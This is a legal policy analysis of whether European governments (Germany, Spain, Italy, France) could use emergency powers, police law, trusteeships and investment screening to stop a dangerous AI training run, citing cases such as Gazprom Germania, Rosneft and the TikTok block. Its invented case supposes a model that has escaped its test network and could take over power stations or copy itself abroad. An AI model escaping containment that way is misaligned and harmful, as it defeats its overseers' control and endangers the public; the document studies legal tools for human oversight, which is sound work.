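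Under Article 35, a German state can ask for federal police and soldiers after a natural disaster or an especially serious accident. If the disaster endangers more than one state, the federal government can send them on its own initiative. Article 91 allows similar transfers of police when the democratic order is in danger. If the police cannot cope, Article 87a allows the federal government to send soldiers to protect civilian property and fight armed insurgents. Any of these articles could bring more officers to a data centre, but they would need authority from another law to close it.

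The states of tension (Article 80a) and defence (Article 115a) give the government more power over companies, because they activate laws from the 1960s on supplying the army and the population. One of these laws lets the government regulate how companies produce, deliver and use industrial goods, so it could reserve servers for the army. The Bundestag can also activate such laws by a specific vote, without declaring a state of tension, but only for defence. A commercial training run that alarms the security services would not meet that condition. A foreign army's use of the resulting model against Germany might meet it, since the German government accepts that a cyberattack can count as an armed attack if its effects are comparable.

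Germany has no general emergency power over the economy, only separate laws for particular dangers. A 1975 law lets the government ration electricity when energy supplies are at risk, and the Infection Protection Act allowed the states to close shops and restaurants in 2020, while most factories stayed open. Neither law covers the danger from a computer program.

An authority that wanted to stop the training run would therefore rely on ordinary police law. Each of the 16 states has its own version, but all contain a general clause that allows the measures needed to avert a danger to public safety. The danger must be "concrete", meaning that harm in the particular case is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. The worse the possible harm, the less likely courts require it to be. A small chance that a model will cut off a region's electricity could justify an order,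 even if the same chance of a broken window would not.

The authority must normally act against whoever causes the danger or controls its source, so it could address its order to the company or the data centre's operator. It could address an order to an uninvolved party, such as the electricity supplier, only if nothing else would work in time, and it would then owe that party compensation. If the authority orders immediate enforcement, filing a lawsuit does not suspend the order, though an administrative court can.

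The main limit on police law comes from a 2002 Federal Administrative Court ruling on dangerous dogs. Lower Saxony had restricted the keeping of certain breeds by ordinance, although experts disagreed about whether breed makes a dog dangerous. The court ruled that such uncertainty amounts to a suspicion rather than a danger, and that only the legislature can authorise precautions against a suspected risk. On this reasoning, the police could not stop a training run merely because nobody knows what a model of that size might do. They would need evidence about the model itself. However, German courts generally accept temporary measures to find out whether a suspected danger is real, so a pause of a few days for outside tests could qualify.

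Bavaria lowered the threshold for police action in 2017, so its police can also act against an "impending" danger to especially important interests, such as life, before it becomes concrete. A data centre near Munich would therefore be somewhat easier to close than one in Hamburg.

### Spain

Article 116 of Spain's constitution provides for states of alarm, exception and siege. *Ley Orgánica 4/1981, de 1 de junio* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 1981), which governs all three, allows them only when ordinary powers are insufficient and permits only strictly indispensable measures.

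In a state of alarm, the government can temporarily requisition any kind of property. It can also take charge of industries, factories, workshops and other premises, except private homes, and occupy them temporarily. Nothing in the wording excludes a data centre. The government also takes command of regional and local police as far as it needs them. Cano Bueso (2020), in *El estado de alarma en el ordenamiento del Estado autonómico*, explains that Spain's regions keep their powers during an alarm, but that central measures temporarily displace conflicting regional ones. A regional government that had attracted the data centre with subsidies therefore could not keep it open against a central order.

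The state of exception gives the authorities the most explicit power. Article 26 of the 1981 law lets them take over industries or businesses that may cause or contribute to a disturbance of public order, and suspend their activities, even if the business has not caused any trouble yet. But the government can declare a state of exception only when public order, democratic institutions or essential services are already so gravely disrupted that its ordinary powers cannot restore them.

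The state of siege is for insurrections and other acts of force against the state that the government cannot deal with by other means. It puts a military authority in charge under the government's direction and adds the powers of the other two emergency states. It would matter for AI only in a situation such as rebels seizing the data centre.

In spring 2020 Spain's state of alarm closed shops and restaurants. On 29 March the government went further with a decree-law that put employees in non-essential work on compulsory paid leave from 30 March to 9 April, and they had to make up the hours later. This was formally a labour law measure alongside the state of alarm. It exempted people who could work from home, as well as essential computer services and the installations that support them.

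A similar order would hardly affect an AI project. Construction stops when the builders stay at home, but thousands of chips can keep running with a few technicians on site and engineers supervising from home. To halt a training run, a government would have to order the chips to be shut down.

Members of parliament from Vox, a far-right party, challenged Spain's state of alarm of March 2020. In ruling 148/2021, the Constitutional Court decided by six votes to five that the general confinement of people to their homes had suspended a fundamental right, which the government can do only under a state of exception. The Court upheld the closure of businesses because the restrictions were proportionate and had a basis in law. During an epidemic, the alarm law lets the government use powers from public health legislation, including the power to close premises. Of the closure rules, the Court struck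 down only the health minister's power to modify or extend the list of closures, which would have bypassed the government's duty to report to Congress.

The ruling helps a government that wants to close a data centre, since it confirms that stopping a business does not in itself require a state of exception. However, the link to health legislation would not help against a computer model, so the government would have to rely on its powers to requisition and occupy property.

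The Spanish government could also use its civil protection law of 2015, as it did after the blackout of April 2025 without declaring a state of alarm. The law defines an emergency as a collective risk from an event that puts people or property in imminent danger. When an emergency requires it, the authorities can requisition goods, occupy premises and suspend activities.

### Italy

Italy's constitution has an article on war but no general state of emergency. Governments use decree-laws under Article 77 instead. A decree-law has the force of an act of Parliament as soon as it takes effect. The government must present it to Parliament the same day, and it lapses retroactively if Parliament does not convert it into an ordinary law within 60 days.

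The Italian government can therefore issue a decree-law overnight to deal with an AI danger, even if the danger is not on an existing list of disasters. The decree-law could, for instance, forbid anyone to continue a training run above a certain size until an inspector has approved it. The Constitutional Court can annul a decree-law if necessity and urgency were plainly missing, but an intelligence report that a model had left its test network would probably satisfy the Court.

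The government closed non-essential industry in this way in 2020. A decree-law of 23 February gave the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, power to order measures against the virus. On 22 March he signed a decree that suspended all industrial and commercial production except in the sectors on an attached list. Companies had until 25 March to finish urgent work and ship their goods. Most of industry could restart on 4 May.

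Information and communication services were among the sectors allowed to stay open, and suspended companies could continue any work that their staff could do remotely. Plants that run continuously could keep going if an interruption would cause serious damage or accidents. Their operators had to notify the prefect, the central government's representative in the province, who could still suspend operations. The 2020 shutdown was very broad, but these exemptions left data centres and software companies largely unaffected.

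Ruling 198/2021 of Italy's Constitutional Court arose from a fine for leaving home during the lockdown. The judge hearing the case asked whether Parliament and the government had unlawfully handed legislative power to the prime minister. The Court rejected the challenge to the decree-law of 25 March 2020 because it listed the permitted measures, limited their duration and required them to be proportionate, so the prime minister only chose among them. The Court did not rule on the vaguer February decree-law, which the March one had mostly replaced and which did not apply to the case. A decree-law on AI that let the prime minister take "any necessary measure" against any model would therefore be more vulnerable to challenge than one that listed a pause, an inspection and the sealing of saved copies.

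Italy's civil protection code of 2018 provides a separate national state of emergency. The Council of Ministers can declare it when a man-made disaster has happened or is imminent. The head of the civil protection department can then issue orders that depart from ordinary legislation, within limits the government sets. But these orders are mainly for rescue, relief and the repair of services, and in 2020 the government used decree-laws for its industrial shutdown.

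Italian law also lets mayors, as local officers of the central government, issue urgent orders against serious dangers to public safety after informing the prefect. The mayor of a small town could in theory close a data centre that runs a frontier model, but would have little means of judging the danger without help from Rome. The operator would immediately ask the regional administrative court to suspend the order.

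### France

These questions are least hypothetical in France, where Mistral is based. France also has the most drastic emergency power of the four countries. Article 16 of its constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances demand when there is a grave and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or ability to honour its international commitments. The regular working of the constitutional authorities must also have broken down. After 30 days, parliamentary leaders or 60 members of either chamber can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still apply, and after 60 days the Council must examine this without being asked. Charles de Gaulle used the article in 1961 after generals attempted a coup in Algiers, and no president has used it since. Article 16 would not apply to a dangerous training run, because the government and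 Parliament could still work.

France's ordinary state of emergency dates from the Algerian war. The government can declare it within hours. Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Décret no 2015-1475 du 14 novembre 2015* (2015) brought it into force at midnight on the night of the terrorist attacks in Paris. But its powers over businesses are narrow. *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (1955), in Légifrance's official online edition, lets the authorities close theatres, bars and meeting places, which do not include data centres. The interior minister can interrupt an online service only if it incites or glorifies terrorism.

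The state of emergency would be more useful for getting into the building. If the declaration expressly allows searches, officials may search a place when they have serious reasons to think that someone whose behaviour threatens public safety goes there. They can copy data from computers there, and may seize the equipment if they cannot finish copying during the search. They need a judge's permission to use the data and must normally return the equipment within 15 days. Seizing the servers would interrupt a training run, but the law allows seizure only to secure evidence. An administrative court could annul a seizure whose real purpose was to stop the run.

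The government also has a requisition power in the Defence Code, which Parliament rewrote in 2023. A decree of the Council of Ministers can now requisition any person, company, property or service needed to counter a current or foreseeable threat, if the state has no other suitable means available in time. The state must pay for what it requisitions. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, lists the interests that the code regularly uses to justify exceptional measures: activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, the integrity of the territory and the permanence of its institutions.

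### What the TikTok case adds

French courts also allow the government to go beyond its written powers in exceptional circumstances, a doctrine that began with cases from the First World War. In May 2024, during deadly riots in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia, Prime Minister Gabriel Attal blocked TikTok there for about two weeks. A state of emergency was in force, but its rules did not cover the block because the government had not cited terrorist content as the reason for blocking the app.

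In April 2025 the Conseil d'État declared the block unlawful, but accepted that a prime minister may shut off a social network during particularly serious events if the step is indispensable and nothing less intrusive can be done immediately. The shutdown may last only as long as officials need to find and apply an alternative. Attal had set no such limit when he blocked the whole service.

The TikTok block is the closest French precedent for an emergency halt of a digital service. By analogy, the government might be able to suspend a training run for the few days its experts need to disconnect or contain the model, but not until further notice. The analogy is imperfect because the riots were already under way when the government blocked TikTok. On the other hand, the block restricted the free speech of a whole population, whereas stopping an unreleased model would mainly affect one company's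 business.

### The new French alert

The military planning law that France adopted in August 2026 creates a "state of national security alert", according to Aqui's *Loi de programmation militaire 2024*. Under the bill that deputies debated in the spring, the government would declare this state by decree in response to a "grave and current" threat to national security. According to one amendment in the Assemblée nationale, this wording could cover many situations. Another described the scenario planners had in mind, a major war in Europe in which allied troops might cross France, and criticised the two-month wait before Parliament would vote. In *Amendement n° DN138*, Récalde, Pic and colleagues (2026) proposed that the government inform Parliament within three days and hold a debate, but the defence committee rejected this.

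An ongoing attack by an AI model on hospitals could plausibly meet the bill's definition, but the alert is mainly meant to keep the country running. The bill text in Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 18 mai 2026* (2026) would require operators to immediately report any incident that could interrupt their work. This requirement might give the government early warning of an attack, but it would not provide a basis for closing the laboratory that built the model.

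The *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) also lets the government place a commissioner in a company that holds a defence or security contract. Mistral supplies AI to the French armed forces, so the government might be able to place one there. The commissioner may attend board meetings and demand technical information, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 150,000 euros. In its advice on the bill, the Conseil d'Etat considered this a proportionate limit on business freedom. But a commissioner cannot give the company orders, and may use the company's disclosures only to check that it can meet the state's defence needs. If a commissioner learned at a board meeting that a model had escaped from its test network, the law would not let the government use that information to argue for a halt.

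### Does a dangerous model count as an emergency?

Most of these laws would cover an AI attack that had already disabled hospitals. It could count as an "accident of great magnitude" in Spain, a public disaster in France and a man-made disaster in Italy. In Germany it could count as an especially serious accident even if somebody had deliberately directed the model, because the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that the term includes deliberate acts.

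It is much harder to apply emergency law to a model that has not yet harmed anyone. Spain's state of alarm requires a grave disruption to have occurred, and its state of exception requires one that ordinary powers cannot repair. France's state of emergency covers imminent danger, but only if it results from serious breaches of public order, a condition that riots at a laboratory could meet more easily than a model could.

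Lawyers for the government could argue that the disaster begins when a model escapes, even if it has not yet done any damage. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about Article 35 in a 2012 case on using soldiers against hijacked aircraft. It said that the authorities need not wait for the damage if the events leading to it have already begun and catastrophe is imminent. This argument would help the government act against a model that had copied itself onto outside servers, but not against one that was still in training and had only shown alarming abilities in tests.

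The less dramatic powers are therefore the most useful for prevention. Action under German police law depends on how likely the harm is, the French requisition power covers foreseeable threats, and an Italian decree-law requires only urgency and necessity. The major constitutional emergency powers, such as France's Article 16 or Germany's state of defence, would become available when it was too late for a halt to prevent the first disaster.

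In France, Le Grand Continent's *Le régime d'exception dans la crise majeure* (2026) argues that today's threats are so grave that they call for stronger emergency powers, in an "augmented state of emergency". For AI, broadening the grounds for using emergency powers would help more than making the powers harsher, because several existing powers would be strong enough if the government could use them in time.

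### Can a power to keep a factory running also stop it?

Governments mostly use requisition and occupation to make people work or to obtain goods. In December 2010, Spain declared a state of alarm when air traffic controllers walked out, and placed them under military authority to reopen the airports. In October 2022, French prefects requisitioned workers to get fuel out of depots during a strike. The French law of 2026 has the same aim. It lets the government order vital operators to stockpile critical components for up to six months. If a data centre counted as a vital operator, the state could require it to store spare parts to keep it running.

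Such powers arguably also allow a government to stop an AI project, because whoever lawfully occupies a building decides what happens inside. If the Spanish government took over a data centre during a state of alarm, or the French government requisitioned its computing capacity, the company could no longer use the machines. A government that may take away all use of a property can presumably take the smaller step of forbidding one use of it.

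The counterargument is that legislators gave each power a purpose. The Spanish law of 1981 lets the government take over companies during a shortage or a stoppage of essential services "in order to ensure their functioning". Article 26 separately lets officials suspend a business, but only under a state of exception, which needs the consent of Congress. A court could conclude that the government may not avoid that requirement by occupying a business under the state of alarm. However, the general power to occupy premises, which applies after disasters, has no such stated purpose. It would be absurd if that power let the state occupy a chemical plant after a fire but not turn off a leaking pipe.

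French law lets the government requisition the services needed to counter the threat, and shutting down a computer safely is a service. The government could therefore requisition the data centre's own technicians to disconnect the model, save the latest copy and hand over the keys to the building. This seems a more natural reading of the law than requisitioning 20,000 chips to leave them idle, and it would cost the state far less.

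Italy's decree-laws avoid the problem, because the government can use them either to close a site or to keep it open. It has usually preferred to keep plants open. In 2012 a judge seized parts of the Ilva steelworks in Taranto because its pollution was killing people, and the government responded with a decree-law that let production continue. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 2013 because it tied production to environmental conditions and so balanced jobs against health. In 2018 the Court struck down a similar measure from 2015 because it gave far too little weight to workers' safety. That measure had let Ilva use a blast furnace that a court had seized after a worker's death. A decree-law that protected a dangerous AI project from a prosecutor would therefore have to include real safeguards.

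### The invented case in four countries

Suppose the model in State B's data centre has twice left its test network, and that tests show it can take over power station control systems. It has harmed nobody, and the company expects to finish training in three weeks.

If State B were Germany, the police or a safety authority in a single German state could order a pause the same day. The escapes would count as evidence of a concrete danger, and the company would probably receive no compensation because the danger came from its own project. No state's police force can evaluate a frontier model, but Article 35 obliges all authorities to help one another, so the state could ask the federal cybersecurity office to examine the evidence.

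Spain could act under its civil protection law if it could show that the danger was imminent. A state of alarm would be harder to justify legally until the model had caused a major accident. The company might also have to bear its own losses, because the 1981 law compensates people only for losses from events not attributable to them.

Italy's government could meet in the evening and publish a decree-law that night. The decree could specify exactly what must stop, set penalties and cover saved copies of the model. Parliament would have 60 days to convert it into law, which is longer than the training run has left. A decree-law that named only this company would face closer scrutiny than a general rule for large training runs.

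France could requisition the technicians by decree on the basis of a foreseeable threat, or rely on exceptional circumstances to stop the project very briefly. Nobody has used either power against an AI project, so the company would have a reasonable chance of persuading a judge to suspend the order. In urgent cases about fundamental freedoms, French administrative judges normally rule within 48 hours.

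In all four countries, the order would apply only within the country's borders, so it would not cover copies of the model abroad. Most emergency measures also expire within weeks or months. To keep the project stopped for longer, State B would need a new law or control of the company.

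## Could a government take control of an AI company?

A closure order applies only within one country, but whoever controls the company can also give orders about its staff, contracts and saved models abroad. In 2022 Germany put the German subsidiaries of two Russian energy groups under trusteeship to keep oil and gas flowing. The trusteeships left ownership unchanged. Germany could not use the same law to stop an AI project, but the two cases show how a law for AI might work.

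### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, which traded, transported and stored gas, belonged to Gazprom Export, part of Russia's state gas group. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom Export tried to transfer the company to two obscure Russian firms. One of them, JSC Palmary, ordered Gazprom Germania's liquidation.

An investor from outside the EU needs the German economy ministry's approval to buy an operator of critical infrastructure. According to Enerdata's *Germany's energy regulator takes over Gazprom Germania*, the ministry wanted to find out who was behind the company's buyers before it decided. The ministry's own announcement (BMWK 2022) adds that the parties had broken their duty to report the deal.

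On 4 April the ministry transferred all voting rights in Gazprom Germania until 30 September to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy and telecommunications networks. Four days later the agency decided that the company would appoint Egbert Laege, an experienced energy manager, as administrator. He had full power of attorney but worked alongside the existing management, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2022).

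The ministry relied on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which allows individual orders against dangers from dealings with foreign countries. Verfassungsblog's *Eine “treue Hand” für schwere Zeiten* (2022) called this legal basis doubtful, because the Act provided for a trusteeship by general regulation, not by an order against one company.

Parliament soon created a firmer legal basis. A bill of 26 April proposed adding trusteeships to the Energy Security Act, a law from the 1970s oil crisis, and the Bundestag passed it on 12 May. On 17 June the ministry replaced its April order with one under the new section 17.

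By then the company was in serious financial trouble. Russia had imposed sanctions on it in May and stopped its gas deliveries, so it had to buy replacement gas at very high prices. The government lent it billions of euros and took full ownership in November. The trusteeship ended on 15 December 2022, and the company, now called Securing Energy for Europe, still belongs to the German state.

### What the Energy Security Act allows

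Section 17 allows a trusteeship only if there is a concrete danger that a company operating critical energy infrastructure will otherwise fail to do its part in supplying energy, and this threatens the security of supply. The economy ministry can then transfer the shareholders' votes to a federal body acting as trustee, which may dismiss and appoint managers and give them instructions. The ministry can also require managers to get the trustee's consent before disposing of company assets.

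The owners keep their shares and may sell them. The trustee may not transfer the shares, and may sell company assets only to preserve the company's value. Each order lasts at most six months, but the ministry can renew it.

If a trusteeship is not enough, the government can go further. The table summarises the steps described in *Handlungsspielräume von Bund und Ländern bei Energieversorgungskrisen* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service.

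| Step | When the government may use it | What happens to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship (section 17) | The company may fail in its energy tasks, which threatens supply | They lose their votes but keep their shares |
| Capital measures (section 17a) | A company in trusteeship could not otherwise keep operating | They can lose their whole stake |
| Transfer of assets (section 17b) | Trusteeship cannot secure supply | They keep shares in a company that owns less |
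| Expropriation (sections 18 to 23) | Temporary trusteeship cannot secure supply | They lose their property and receive its market value |

The German government nationalised Gazprom Germania through capital measures, which can cancel a company's existing shares and issue new ones to the state. If the government instead expropriates shares, it must return them to private ownership once security of supply allows.

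### Rosneft Deutschland

Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, had two subsidiaries in Berlin, Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing. Together they held almost 12 per cent of Germany's refining capacity, including through a majority stake in the Schwedt refinery, which supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport.

In March 2022 Rosneft Deutschland told the ministry that it might become insolvent. Important business partners, including its main bank, were refusing to work with it even where EU sanctions allowed them to. The ministry wrote a letter to reassure them, but later declined to write another and considered a trusteeship instead.

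In August the ministry received confidential warnings that the owners were trying to take money out of the subsidiaries. The Federal Administrative Court's full ruling, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2023), sets out the evidence. Rosneft reportedly wanted up to six months' advance payment for oil. At about 300 million euros a month, six months' payment would have used all of Rosneft Deutschland's cash, 1.8 billion euros.

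The ministry put both companies under the Federal Network Agency's control by an order dated 14 September and published two days later. The ministry did not give the owners a formal hearing first. They sued, arguing that they should have had a hearing and that the order was disproportionate.

The Federal Administrative Court heard witnesses and dismissed the case on 14 March 2023, a day before the first order was due to expire. It accepted that even a very short hearing could have given Rosneft time to strip the companies of their assets. It judged the danger by what the ministry knew in September 2022, and required only a low probability of failure because a secure energy supply is so important.

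Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) found that the owners of Rosneft's German subsidiaries were not entitled to compensation, according to its press release *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023). The six-month trusteeship left their shares and the basis of their returns intact, so it was not an expropriation. The court also found the order compatible with EU law, although Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023) described many questions of constitutional, EU and international law as still open.

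The ministry renewed the trusteeship six times. In February 2026 it moved the trusteeship to a new legal basis, section 6a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, and removed the time limit. The EU had banned business with the two companies but made an exception for companies in a national trusteeship. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026) explains that the agency's powers have not changed and that the trusteeship will end when the ban does. Rosneft sued again, but *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026) reported in October that the case was on hold.

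A measure that began with a six-month limit has lasted more than four years. A government could keep control of an AI company for just as long if the law let it renew the order whenever the danger persisted.

### Why the Act does not reach an AI company

Section 17 covers only critical infrastructure in the energy sector. German law also treats large data centres as critical infrastructure, but in the information technology sector. An AI company could come under the Act if it or another company in its group operated a large power station. Even then, the government would have to show a threat to the energy supply.

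The Act's purpose is a bigger obstacle, because the trustee must work to keep the company running. The owners of the two Rosneft companies argued that the ministry had used the trusteeship to impose an embargo on Russian oil without a legal basis. The court rejected this argument because the ministry's files showed that the ministry feared the companies would collapse. A similar argument would probably succeed if a ministry's files showed that it had taken over a power company to stop its sister company from training a model.

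According to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (2026), section 6a covers companies on Germany's list of sensitive businesses for investment screening, not just energy companies. The list includes developers of certain AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks. But section 6a applies only if the company is also subject to the EU's ban on business with certain Russian state-owned companies and those acting for them. An AI laboratory that Rosneft controlled might qualify, but the company in the invented case would not.

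Governments have begun to intervene in technology companies in a similar way. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to issue an order allowing it to block major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended the order in November.

### What a law for AI would have to specify

Legislators would first have to define which companies the law covers. They could use the AI Act's category of models with systemic risk, but they would need to include companies that are still training their first model and have no customers. A threshold based on planned computation would cover those companies too.

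An AI law would also need a different test of danger, because the energy law's test covers the harm from a company ceasing to operate rather than continuing. Legislators could adopt the standard of concrete danger from German police law and also require proof that a milder order would not work.

The law would have to define the trustee's task with particular care, stating that the trustee may stop training or running a model and whether the state may use the model. A government that had taken over a company because its model could break into foreign networks might be tempted to give the model to its intelligence service. Parliament could forbid this, or require a court's approval before the trustee restarted the project.

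Compensation would be harder to deny than in the Rosneft case. The court there relied on the trusteeship's short duration and on the limits that preserved the company's value, but an AI trustee might have to destroy the company's most valuable asset. The government could argue that the company had caused the danger itself, which usually rules out compensation under German police law. That argument would be more convincing for a pause than for permanently deleting a model that engineers might have made safe.

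Legislators could copy two procedural rules from section 6a. The ministry may skip a hearing if holding one would endanger the purpose of the trusteeship, and a lawsuit does not suspend the order, whereas an appeal against a Euratom sanction normally does suspend it. Both rules would matter even more for AI, because a warning would give engineers time to send a model's weights abroad.

### What a trustee could do that a closure order could not

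If the police closed a data centre, the company's managers would still control the passwords and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. A trustee could order them to list every copy, block remote access and move the weights to storage that only a few people could open. The trustee could dismiss any manager who refused, but could not recover a copy that an employee had already secretly taken.

A trustee could also keep paying the staff. If the company were closed instead, its engineers might continue the same work at a rival, taking their knowledge of how the model behaves and where its copies are. A trustee could not force them to stay, but could offer them work on testing and containing the model. Laege's appointment alongside Gazprom Germania's managers is a useful precedent, because an outside administrator would need help from people who understood the company's systems.

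The trustee could then shut down the training run safely. Cutting the power without warning might destroy records that investigators need, and would not stop copies of the model on other machines. The trustee could have the engineers first disconnect the model from outside networks and save the records, then stop the run and search for other copies. If customers already relied on the model, the company could move them to an older version before switching off the newer one.

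The trustee could do all this across borders, because the company's contracts and access rights extend to other countries. If State A had such a law, its trustee could make the company end its training run in State B and secure copies in a third country. Foreign subsidiaries would normally have to follow the trustee's instructions, though a foreign court might not recognise the trustee's authority.

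State B could not transfer the voting rights in a company registered in State A. If the company ran its data centre through a subsidiary in State B, State B could take over the subsidiary, as Germany did with Rosneft's companies in Berlin. If the company only rented the machines, State B could put the data centre's operator in trusteeship and stop the run, but it would not gain control of the developer or of copies of the model elsewhere. Trusteeship would therefore give the most power to State A, whose government least wants to stop the project.

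## Could investment screening be used to stop an AI project?

Investment screening laws let a government review who is buying into a strategic company and block the purchase or attach conditions. Italy's version, the golden power, also covers some of the company's own decisions, such as moving its registered office abroad. If State A in the invented case were Italy, its government could probably block the company's sale to an American buyer, but would find it much harder to stop the training run.

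### How the golden power works

Italy created the golden power by decree-law in 2012, after the Commission had decided to take the country to court over the special rights the state kept in privatised companies. The preamble to *Decreto-legge del 15/03/2012 n. 21* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2012) gives the conflict between those rights and free movement rules as the reason for the reform.

Article 1 of the decree-law covers defence and national security. Article 2 at first covered only energy, transport and communications, but Italy later extended it to the sectors in the EU's 2019 screening regulation, which include AI. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the government required investors to notify purchases in all these sectors without defining them further. *New developments in Golden Power*, a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes the legal uncertainty that followed. A prime ministerial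 decree then listed the strategic assets. Its Article 9 includes AI, robotics and semiconductors, according to a dossier from the Senato della Repubblica. The list took effect on 14 January 2021, according to RPLT's *Italian Golden Power regime*.

An investor from outside the EU must notify the government if it buys control of a company with strategic AI assets, or if it buys a stake of 10 per cent or more worth at least one million euros. An EU investor normally has no such duty for an AI company unless the company's work also counts as strategic for defence.

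The company must notify some of its own decisions too. In the consolidated text that Certifico published in December 2022, these include any decision that gives someone outside the EU ownership, control or use of strategic assets, for example through a merger or a pledge to a lender. It must also notify decisions to move its registered office outside the EU, dissolve itself or put strategic assets to a different use. It must notify within ten days and before carrying out the decision.

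The government then has 45 days to respond, up from 15 before a 2019 reform, according to JD Supra. This period can be paused once for questions to the company and once for questions to others. If the government does nothing within the period, the deal can go ahead. The government may veto a deal only if conditions would not be enough. If a company ignores a veto, the company's decision is void, and the government can order it to restore the earlier situation at its own expense. The fine can reach twice the value of the deal and is at least 1 per cent of the companies' combined turnover.

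For AI assets outside defence, the government can veto a company's decision only if an exceptional situation threatens serious harm to public interests and national and EU sector rules do not already cover that situation. An AI company would argue that the AI Act already covers dangerous models. The government could answer that the Act does not let anyone stop the transfer of a model's weights abroad.

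### Pirelli

The Italian government can intervene in a company even when no shares are sold, as it did with the tyre maker Pirelli in 2023. Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned chemicals group, held 37 per cent of Pirelli. Pirelli's main shareholders notified the government of a renewed agreement on how they would run the company, and in June the government approved it with conditions.

Some conditions let Camfin, an Italian shareholder led by Pirelli's long-time head Marco Tronchetti Provera, choose the chief executive, and required four-fifths of the board to support certain strategic decisions. Others protected Pirelli's sensor technology. The sensors sit inside tyres and collect data about vehicles, roads and locations, and the government named AI among the fields in which this technology mattered. The conditions also barred Sinochem from directing Pirelli's business or obtaining its sensitive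 information.

If an Italian AI company rewrote its shareholders' agreement, the government could get a similar chance to intervene. But the conditions imposed on Pirelli determined who could control the company and see its data, and did not stop it from making tyres or sensors.

### UniCredit and Banco BPM

The government went further in a bank takeover. In November 2024 UniCredit, one of Italy's two largest banks, offered about 10 billion euros in shares for its rival Banco BPM. Both banks are Italian, but the golden power covers even domestic deals in finance.

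In April 2025 the government approved the bid on four main conditions. UniCredit had to end its business in Russia within nine months, maintain its ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years, keep up its financing of Italian projects, and preserve the investments in Italian securities held by Anima, Banco BPM's fund manager.

UniCredit challenged the conditions in the regional administrative court of Lazio, which hears cases against the central government. On 12 July 2025 the court struck down the five-year lending requirement and the condition on project finance, but upheld the conditions on Anima and Russia. The Russia condition is the closest the golden power has come to a halt order, because it required a company to end an existing activity and the court accepted the security grounds. A condition on an AI project would need a similarly clear link to security.

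However, the conditions applied only if the bid succeeded. UniCredit withdrew the bid ten days after the ruling, blaming uncertainty over the golden power, so it never had to leave Russia under the decree. An AI company could likewise escape a condition against training by giving up the deal that triggered it.

The Commission also objected. It had approved the merger in June under EU competition law, which gives it sole responsibility for reviewing the largest mergers and lets governments add only justified restrictions. De Falco (2025), in an Italian banking law journal, reports that the Commission wrote to Italy about the conditions and gave it 20 working days to respond. On 21 November 2025 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy over the golden power law itself. Agence Europe's *Italy criticised for decree granting ‘golden power’ for bank takeovers* reports the Commission's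 concern that the law, as Italy applied it, allowed unjustified interventions on economic grounds.

Italy responded with Law 4/2026, as *Golden Power reform in the financial sector* (Merola, Rosi and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Monitor Italia Europa* (AIPB, 2026) describes the amendment, under which the deadline for notifying the government starts only after certain other proceedings on the deal have finished. The law also expressly includes "national economic and financial security" among the interests the government may protect where sector rules do not protect them adequately. It applies only to finance, according to *Italian FDI rules* (LCA, 2026), so AI companies remain under the old rules.

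Both cases were still open on 1 December 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit* reports that the Commission was still assessing the reply Italy had sent in January, and that the separate case about the UniCredit conditions had no date for a decision. The Commission wants Italian law to set clear criteria that make the government justify each intervention on security grounds. A day earlier, The News International's *EU commission promises ‘enforcement actions’ against Italy* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the Commission would use "every tool available" against barriers to mergers. The dispute should make Italy more careful about attaching broad industrial demands to an AI deal.

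### France and Germany

France screens foreign investment in companies whose AI research is meant for sensitive activities, such as defence or the protection of vital infrastructure. The economy minister must approve any foreign takeover of such a company. Investors from outside the EU and its close partners also need approval to hold more than 25 per cent of the votes, or 10 per cent in a listed company. The Dutch company ASML appears to have needed no approval when it bought about 11 per cent of Mistral in 2025, because it is an EU investor and did not take control.

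Under German law, an investor from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association must notify the economy ministry before it acquires 20 per cent of the votes in a company whose AI could be put to certain dangerous uses, such as carrying out automated cyberattacks or impersonating people to spread disinformation. Until the ministry approves the deal, the company may not give the buyer certain security-related information. This could prevent the buyer from obtaining a model's weights during the review, but the company could continue training.

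### The new EU regulation

From 17 January 2028, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require every member state to screen foreign investments in developers of the most capable AI models. It entered into force in July 2026 and will replace the 2019 regulation, which set up cooperation between governments but did not require them to screen investments.

The EU's revised investment screening regulation has a list of mandatory sectors, which includes companies that conduct research in or develop technology for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or general-purpose models suitable for space or defence. Investors from outside the EU will need approval before they acquire effective influence over such a company. The words "research" and "develop" suggest that the rule applies before a company sells anything. But the regulation takes its definitions from the AI Act, so a company still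 training its first model could dispute whether the model qualifies.

The host state, where the target company is established, makes the final decision. Other governments can send comments and the Commission can issue an opinion. The host does not have to follow these, but it must give them "due consideration" and explain any disagreement within a week of its decision taking effect. If an American fund wanted to buy a stake in the invented company, State B could warn State A about the model, and State A could still approve the purchase.

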